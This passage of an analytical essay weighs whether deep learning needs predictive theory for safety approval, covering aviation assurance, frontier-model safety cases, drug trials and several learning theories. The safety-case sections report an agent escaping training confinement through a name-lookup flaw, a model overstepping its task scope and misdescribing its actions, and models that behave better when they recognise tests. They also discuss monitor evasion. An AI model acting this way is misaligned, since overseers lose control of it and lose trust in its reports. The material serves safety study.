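Some machine-learning researchers share these worries. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper he had written with Recht. Synced (2017) reported that Rahimi told the audience "machine learning has become alchemy". He acknowledged that alchemists made useful discoveries, but said they also believed that leeches cured diseases. He read out an email from an engineer whose network's error rate had jumped from under 25 per cent to about 99.97 per cent after another team changed how a software library rounded numbers.

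Rahimi accepted trial and error for some systems. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes his written version: "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine". He was concerned about systems that affect health care and public debate.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone understood them in theory, as with the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He also thought Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because a preference for methods with good theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade. He compared using only well-understood methods to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. *Looking for car keys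 under the streetlight* (2018), on the blog Windows on Theory, takes up that image but compares the field with cryptography before Claude Shannon and public-key methods gave it a theory, a period it also likens to alchemy.

Neither man changed his position much. In 2018 Rahimi and colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and run sanity tests on its results. LeCun repeated his historical argument in a 2019 lecture. Tomaso Poggio, who directs a research centre on intelligence at MIT, gave a similar example in CBMM's *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020). Alessandro Volta published his battery in 1800, and telegraphs and electric motors followed before James Clerk Maxwell produced a theory some 60 years later. On the same panel, Lorenzo Rosasco recalled that the methods of 15 years earlier were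 simple enough for theory to guide their design, but he was not sure that current deep learning theory is useful to practitioners.

LeCun's history is largely right, but it also includes steam boilers, whose explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. Engineers made boilers safer mainly with better plates, inspections and overload tests. This partly supports LeCun, since safety did not require a complete theory. But an overload test works only if a system that survives a harder case will also survive an easier one.

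Much of the dispute goes away if we separate inventing a method from approving its use. Researchers can explore a method nobody understands at little risk to the public, but an engineer who certifies a braking system has to say how often it will fail. An engineer approving a system would most need a theory of how it can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Communications of the ACM that AI lacks this "survival/robustness theory", though it has some theories of what intelligence is and how to design it.

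### What aviation regulators do

Regulators require aircraft software developers to follow a disciplined process, rather than to provide a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, the standard that most developers follow, the process is stricter the more harm a failure could do. Developers write down every requirement, link each to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and show that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. At the strictest level, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can by itself change that decision's outcome.

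These checks reveal little about a neural network. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single input image may run nearly all of them. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement such as "detect the runway in rain".

In 2019 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera systems for pilots, began to look for a substitute. Their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, uses a system that finds a runway in camera images as its main example. The ordinary process follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean extended it into a W by adding steps for the data and the training. Developers must show that the data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, check the trained network, and check it again after converting it to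 run on the aircraft's hardware, since the conversion can change its outputs.

The two organisations also examined whether generalisation bounds could connect a network's error on training data to its error in flight. They found the available bounds too loose for large networks, so most of the practical evidence had to come from data held back for testing. They still concluded that a form of assurance for learned systems was feasible, provided that training stops before the system enters service and the safety assessment covers the whole system, not just the network.

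Assessing the whole system rather than the network alone can help a lot. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in one picture out of 100, and the system raises a false guidance signal only after five wrong pictures in a row. If the errors were independent, a false signal would occur about once in ten billion sequences of five pictures. But fog or glare can spoil successive pictures together, so multiplying the five probabilities relies on the same independence assumption that Butler and Finelli reject for redundant programs. A second instrument that does not use the camera, or the run-time assurance described in the previous section, gives better protection.

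EASA expanded these ideas in its March 2024 guidance. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and gave the industry three months to comment. The proposal covers systems that assist or team up with a person, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It is not yet binding, and EASA planned further rules to apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

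The industry is writing its own standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began work in 2019 on a document that will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee missed several target dates and was still drafting it in 2025. The first version covers systems that developers train before use and excludes those that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction in its 2024 roadmap, and recommends beginning with uses where a failure would do little harm. Both regulators have in effect responded to the lack of theory by limiting what a network may do.

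### Safety cases for frontier models

A language model that works on open-ended tasks is harder to limit in this way. Until recently, developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, relied chiefly on tests after training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after writing tests for these failures and adding monitoring.

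OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster.

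A safety case starts with a claim such as "this training run will not harm outsiders" and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should add three layers of protection by training the model in ways that don't reward misconduct, confining it to a closed computing environment, and monitoring what it does. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new discovery invalidates the case, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs at once.

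That last requirement resembles what control engineers do when an assumption fails. But control engineers can use a theorem to get from their assumptions to their conclusion, while an AI safety case relies mostly on measurements. If testers plant 300 examples of misconduct and the monitor catches them all, the same calculation as for flight hours lets them be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent, but only of misconduct that resembles the planted examples.

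Some claims about confinement come closer to ordinary engineering, because engineers can inspect which cables and permissions connect a computer to the internet. Even these claims can be wrong. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to train offline used a flaw in the name-lookup system to reach a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under guidelines OpenAI published eight days later, a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

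By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of development. It relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. If confinement fails in one attempt out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one out of 100, both fail in one attempt out of 100,000, if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a model skilled enough to find a hole in its confinement may also be good at avoiding notice. In the worst case, the monitor misses every attempt that gets through, and the combined rate is one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli's argument about redundant programs therefore applies here too, with the added difficulty that the model itself may cause both failures.

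OpenAI has also invited outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Assessors can partly check the first claim by examining the training data and rewards, though they have no theory for predicting which habits a model will acquire from those rewards. The second and third can only summarise finite experience, like a record of hours without an accident. The fourth depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning in a form that monitors can follow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had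 promised.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines also cover only one kind of training, and not the deployment of the finished model.

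### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests it went beyond its task without asking permission, and in others it described its actions inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor on both counts, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

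This case shows that approval by testing can work. The problems were common enough to appear in tests, and OpenAI gave up a planned product because of them. The case also shows two of the engineers' complaints. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, but Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. OpenAI had improved one behaviour while another got worse, and it learned the size of both changes by testing the finished model. It also did not know why this had happened when it cancelled the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company still planned to investigate the cause.

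### Medicines are approved on trials too

Defenders of testing can point out that regulators approve medicines without a theory that predicts their effects. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they work. A drug company must show that patients who take the drug do better on the whole than similar patients who don't.

Some neural networks can meet the same standard. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, compared mammogram reading supported by AI with the usual reading by two radiologists. Early results showed at least as many cancers found with AI, and 44 per cent less reading work. Nobody had to analyse the network to show this. A good trial is strong evidence for a product that is meant to improve an average outcome and whose mistakes affect one person at a time.

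Trials are much weaker evidence about rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a further trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators accept some of this risk because sick people benefit from treatment, and they keep collecting reports after approval. They do not claim that a drug harms fewer than one patient in a billion. Anyone who cites medicines to justify a network in a flight-control system would also have to argue for a much lower safety standard.

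Drug developers also have advantages that AI developers lack. They can usually reduce the risk by lowering the dose, and the first volunteers typically receive no more than a tenth of the dose that animal studies suggest is safe. An approved drug stays the same molecule for decades, so experience with it accumulates, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. One patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an input that lets an attacker exploit one copy may work on all of them.

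A drug also has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether this happens. If a model breaks its limits in one real task out of 100 but recognises every test and behaves well in it, neither 10,000 tests nor 100,000 will show a violation.

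## What would an adequate theory have to provide, and is one within reach?

With an adequate theory, an engineer could reject a design for a pedestrian detector before training it, and could tell when a finished detector was operating outside the conditions it was built for. The LMS formulas let an engineer do most of this for an echo canceller. The table lists what these formulas provide and what a detector's designer would need. The figures for the detector are invented.

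| The theory must supply | LMS echo canceller | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that engineers can measure beforehand | Number of weights, step size, signal power | Architecture, training settings, statistics of the road pictures |
| A predicted quantity with an error bar | Excess error of 10 per cent, give or take 1 | 2 per cent of pedestrians missed, give or take 0.5 |
| Conditions under which the prediction holds | Small steps, steady signal statistics | Unknown |
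| A check that the conditions hold in use | Measure the signal's power again during the call | Unknown |
| The disturbances it covers | Any disturbance, in proportion to its energy | Stated limits on fog, camera shake and dirt on the lens |

A test set already gives an error rate with an error bar, but only for a network that has been trained and only for images from the same source as the test set.

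Average-case theory could supply the predicted error, because an error rate is an average. It could also supply the error bar, if theorists compared its predictions with measurements on many trained networks, as Flores and Widrow compared theirs with simulations. The disturbances need worst-case proof, because if an attacker can choose the disturbance, or fog can spoil every frame at once, the engineer needs a statement that holds for every disturbance within the limits. Very rare failures are hard for both kinds of theory to handle. A failure rate of one in a billion is also an average, but a theory accurate to 0.1 percentage points can't distinguish it from one in 2,000.

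### Why the theory needs a description of the data

Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two, and the six known labels rule out none of them. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two, and neither right in one, so on average it does no better than a coin toss. The same counting works for any number of inputs, so a learner that beats chance on some tasks must do worse than chance on others. Simon and colleagues credit this no-free-lunch theorem to a 1996 paper by Wolpert.

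Learning is still possible despite the theorem, because nearly all possible labellings look random and nobody needs to learn them. But any guarantee of low error has to exclude some tasks. Hoeffding's formula avoids this restriction only because it measures how well a network has done and doesn't guarantee how well the next network will do.

For the random-label experiments of 2016, a theory that used only the architecture and the training settings would wrongly predict the same generalisation gap for true labels as for random ones.

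The designer of an LMS filter describes the data with the input correlation matrix R. Nobody knows the equivalent for photographs or text, although Simon and colleagues list some candidates. For example, images and sounds have similar patterns at many scales, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages.

Even a crude statistic of this kind can lead to a prediction. Suppose a model has to learn many separate facts, and the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to 1/k². Once the model has learned the K most common facts, the total frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/K, so learning ten times as many facts cuts the remaining error by a factor of ten. If the frequencies fall only as 1/k^1.3, learning ten times as many only halves it. Power laws in the data are one proposed explanation for scaling laws, but the architecture and the optimiser may also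 matter.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. One reason for their optimism is that network training is a computer program, so researchers know its equations and can record every weight, gradient and loss, whereas control engineers never know their plant exactly. Simon and colleagues think training is hard to understand because it is complex and because there is no simple description of the data.

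Their evidence comes from five lines of research:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Other networks become simpler as their width or depth grows without limit, as with the neural tangent kernel.
- Simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, describe some overall measurements.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some training settings from everything else, as μP does for width.
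- Networks that differ in design or training data often end up with similar solutions.

The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no bends between them. Suppose such a network has to learn two components of a task, one of strength 4 and one of strength 1, and represents each as a product of two equal weights. If s is the strength and u the product, training by very small steps changes u at the rate

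2u(s − u).

When both products start at 0.001, the strong component is half learned after about 1.04 units of time, when the weak one is less than 1 per cent complete. The weak one is half learned after about 3.45 units. A single-layer filter with uncorrelated inputs of equal power would learn both at the same rate. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so the solvable model reflects a real tendency, but it doesn't predict how long a practical network will take to learn.

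Work on training settings has produced more usable results. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the step size of stochastic gradient descent and halves the number of steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Theorists argue that for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the step size should grow only with the square root of the batch size. An engineer who moves from batches of 256 to 1,024 would therefore multiply the step size by four for stochastic gradient descent and by two for Adam.

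The evidence that different models learn similar solutions is striking but harder to interpret. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. The second result depends on the measure of similarity, and researchers have not agreed on one.

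### What learning mechanics asks of itself

Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for a theory of deep learning. It should be fundamental, starting from the training equations, and it should be mathematical and predictive. It should be comprehensive enough to cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one account, though not in every detail. It should also be intuitive, useful and humble.

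Several of these qualities match the engineer's list. A mathematical and predictive theory would supply a number that experiments can test. A humble theory would state where it stops working, and so supply the conditions under which it holds. A useful theory would, for example, reduce trial and error over training settings, provide better tools for designing data sets and give AI safety a rigorous foundation. Engineers have used Hooke's law for centuries, so they could do without a fundamental or intuitive theory, but both qualities would make it easier to see when a prediction might fail.

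The engineer's list also contains two things that the seven requirements omit: a check that the conditions hold during use and a stated set of disturbances. The second is missing because the programme favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That preference is reasonable for explaining how networks learn, since most worst-case bounds on the generalisation gap are too loose to explain anything. But a theory that describes typical behaviour accurately can still miss the one pattern of tiny changes to an image that makes a network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

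### Is the theory possible, and would it matter?

The most obvious objection that Simon and colleagues answer is that capable people have tried for decades without success. LawrenceC writes in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that the random-label experiments arguably killed the classical approach, while conceding that no single paper ever kills a field. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have worked well only recently, experiments are now cheap, many physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the field, and most sciences took decades to mature. The history of adaptive control supports the last point, since theorists took decades to explain the MIT rule's failures.

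Another objection is that solvable models are far too simple to explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Some people say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, but Simon and colleagues argue that a model needs to be studied at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology. Others want a theory of data instead, which Simon and colleagues agree is half of the task. Still others expect AI systems to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues think human scientists are more likely to do so, with AI's help, and add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

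Sceptics also say that learning mechanics mostly explains what experimenters have already found. Ege Erdil made this complaint about deep learning theory in general in 2023, in a comment on an essay discussed below, and asked for predictions of results nobody had yet seen. The edge of stability partly fits the complaint, because experimenters measured it before theorists explained it. But Newton also explained planetary orbits that Kepler had already described. A fairer test is whether a theory gives the right numbers for new cases. The central flow does this for full-batch training runs, though it takes more computation than the runs themselves.

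The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. μP is the clearest practical success, but sceptics point out that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a toy model. Imbue, which employs Simon and has an interest in the programme's success, reports in its summary of Simon and colleagues that developers use μP to train production-scale language models. μP is a counterexample to the charge that theory explains only known facts. Theorists first found that the usual scaling freezes the hidden layers of very wide networks, then looked for one that doesn't, and engineers later used it on models that nobody had trained before. Simon and colleagues also mention new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. These are real uses, but none lets an engineer calculate how often a detector will fail.

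Even a successful learning mechanics might not identify the algorithm that a given network has learned. An auditor who wants to know why a particular detector missed a pedestrian would still have to study that detector.

### Singular learning theory

In a neural network, many parameter settings give the same predictions, whereas in an ordinary statistical model each setting gives different ones. The two-weight network, for example, makes the same predictions for every pair of weights with ab = 1. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to calculate how this affects learning.

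Consider all the weights, within some fixed region, whose loss is below a small number ε. For the two-weight network they form a strip along the curve ab = 1, with a width proportional to √ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the strip ten times narrower. If the loss were an ordinary bowl with a single lowest point, the weights would form an ellipse, and its area would shrink 100 times. In general, apart from logarithms, the volume is proportional to

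ε^λ,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is ½ for the network and 1 for the bowl. Watanabe proved that, as the number of examples n grows, the average excess loss of Bayesian learning approaches λ/n, provided the model can represent the true source. For an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters. The network with two weights therefore learns as efficiently as an ordinary model with one, and a network with a million weights might have a λ far below 500,000.

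This formula predicts a quantity under stated conditions, which is more than most theories do. But it assumes Bayesian learning, which averages over all weights according to how well they fit the data, while networks are trained by gradient descent, which follows a single path. The formula also applies in the limit of many examples, and λ depends on the true source of the data. Engineers don't know that source, so they can estimate λ only by sampling weights near those of a trained network.

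Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, argued that singular learning theory is the most likely route to a theory of deep learning because it connects the structure of individual models with the properties of a whole class. He dismissed most other work, including the neural tangent kernel, as resting on wrong assumptions and measures. A commenter, interstice, replied that a theory should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did this less well than the kernel. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence. Three years later, Simon and colleagues described researchers who use singular learning theory as seeking the same kind of theory with different tools.

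### Do we already have the explanation?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that the supposed puzzles of deep learning also occur in simpler models, and that long-standing tools such as PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds explain them. His main idea is a soft preference for simplicity. The designer uses a very flexible model that favours simple solutions when they fit the data, rather than limiting what the model can express.

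Infinitely many polynomials with ten coefficients pass through the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose we choose the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared coefficients, where the weight grows tenfold with each higher power of x. That curve is about 0.99x + 0.01x³, which is almost a straight line. If the middle point moves up to 0.3, the curve gains a constant of 0.3 and a term of about −0.3x². The polynomial has more than three times as many coefficients as there are points, but it bends only as much as it must to fit them.

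Wilson's argument explains how an overparameterised model can generalise at all. It weakens the claim that neural networks defy statistics, and Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for compressed language models support Wilson's argument. The engineer's question remains open, because those bounds become available only after training and are often far above the measured error. Nobody has written down the penalty that gradient descent applies to a large network either, whereas the polynomial's designer chose its penalty. Simon and colleagues cite Wilson for the idea that deep learning favours simple functions. They consider it an important principle, but say that explaining how training produces this preference will require studying the training process closely.

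### A formula for one training run

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, make a more ambitious claim. They aim to explain benign overfitting, double descent and "grokking", in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data, with one set of formulas. The central one is

change in test outputs = A × change in training outputs, with A = G D⁺.

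D measures how strongly the training examples influence each other's outputs, and G measures how strongly they influence the test outputs, both summed over the whole training run. Both use the neural tangent kernel, recalculated as the weights change, and account for how the training errors shrink. D⁺ is a generalised inverse of D.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight, which starts at zero, and trains on the inputs 1 and 2 with labels 1 and 2. The weight becomes 1, so the output for a test input of 3 rises from 0 to 3. Here A consists of 0.6 and 1.2, and 0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3. If noise changes the labels to 1.2 and 1.9, the best weight is still 1 and the test output stays the same, because a model with one weight can't reproduce that pattern of noise. Litman and Guo call the directions that training can't affect the "reservoir", and prove that errors there have no effect on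 any test output. If the noisy labels are 1.1 and 2.2 instead, the weight becomes 1.1 and the test output is wrong by 0.3.

The formula holds for any data, but it assumes squared error, infinitely small training steps and outputs that vary smoothly with the weights. The smoothness assumption strictly excludes the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a small experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, so the network was far from the regime in which the kernel stays fixed. The predicted changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 16.5 per cent.

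An engineer could not use this formula to choose a design, because calculating A requires the test inputs and the kernel at every stage of training, and by then the network's test outputs are available directly. The account of benign overfitting also doesn't explain why noise that a network has fitted exactly does so little harm. The reservoir holds only errors that training leaves in place, so it can't contain that noise.

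For noise outside the reservoir, Litman and Guo argue that stochastic gradient descent moves the test outputs steadily in directions where examples agree, while random noise makes them wander but mostly cancels out. Their proof assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradient by an amount that shrinks as 1/n. This assumption is a form of algorithmic stability, and theorists have not proved it for deep networks as engineers train them.

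The most practical result is a rule for updating weights. In a batch of b examples, let m be the average gradient for one weight and v the variance of that gradient between examples. The rule changes the weight only if

m² > v/(b − 1).

With 17 examples and an average gradient of 0.1, the weight moves if the standard deviation is 0.3, but not if it is 0.5. Litman and Guo added a version of this rule to Adam and trained a small Transformer on division modulo 97. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on new problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 without the rule. They also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on another AI model's preferences between pairs of answers, after reversing 30 per cent of those preferences. The rule raised its accuracy in picking the preferred answer from 56.6 to 64.1 per cent. These results are encouraging for an optimiser, but none tests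 a prediction of error made before training.

### Which parts are within reach?

Simon and colleagues list ten open questions that they expect a theory to resolve within a decade. Among other things, they want to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, eliminate as many training settings as possible and find the few statistics of natural data that determine what a network learns. Answering these questions would let engineers predict the average error of a new design from measurements of its data, much as they do for a filter. The work on μP and the edge of stability makes this a reasonable hope, though no theory yet makes it possible for a practical network.

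Such a theory could also supply part of the missing check. If a few statistics of the road pictures determined a detector's error, a car could measure them as it drove and warn when they left the range the theory covers. This would work only for statistics that can be computed from the pictures alone. Someone would still have to label the pictures to measure a statistic that involves the correct labels, such as how often a dark blurred shape is a person.

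The ten questions do not cover how far a trained network's output can move under a stated disturbance. For a vision network, answering that would require measurable limits on fog or camera movement, a formula for how fog or movement changes the picture, and a proof that covers every picture within those limits. Verifiers already provide such proofs for small camera movements in a known room. Extending them to a road depends more on describing the road than on understanding how the network learned.
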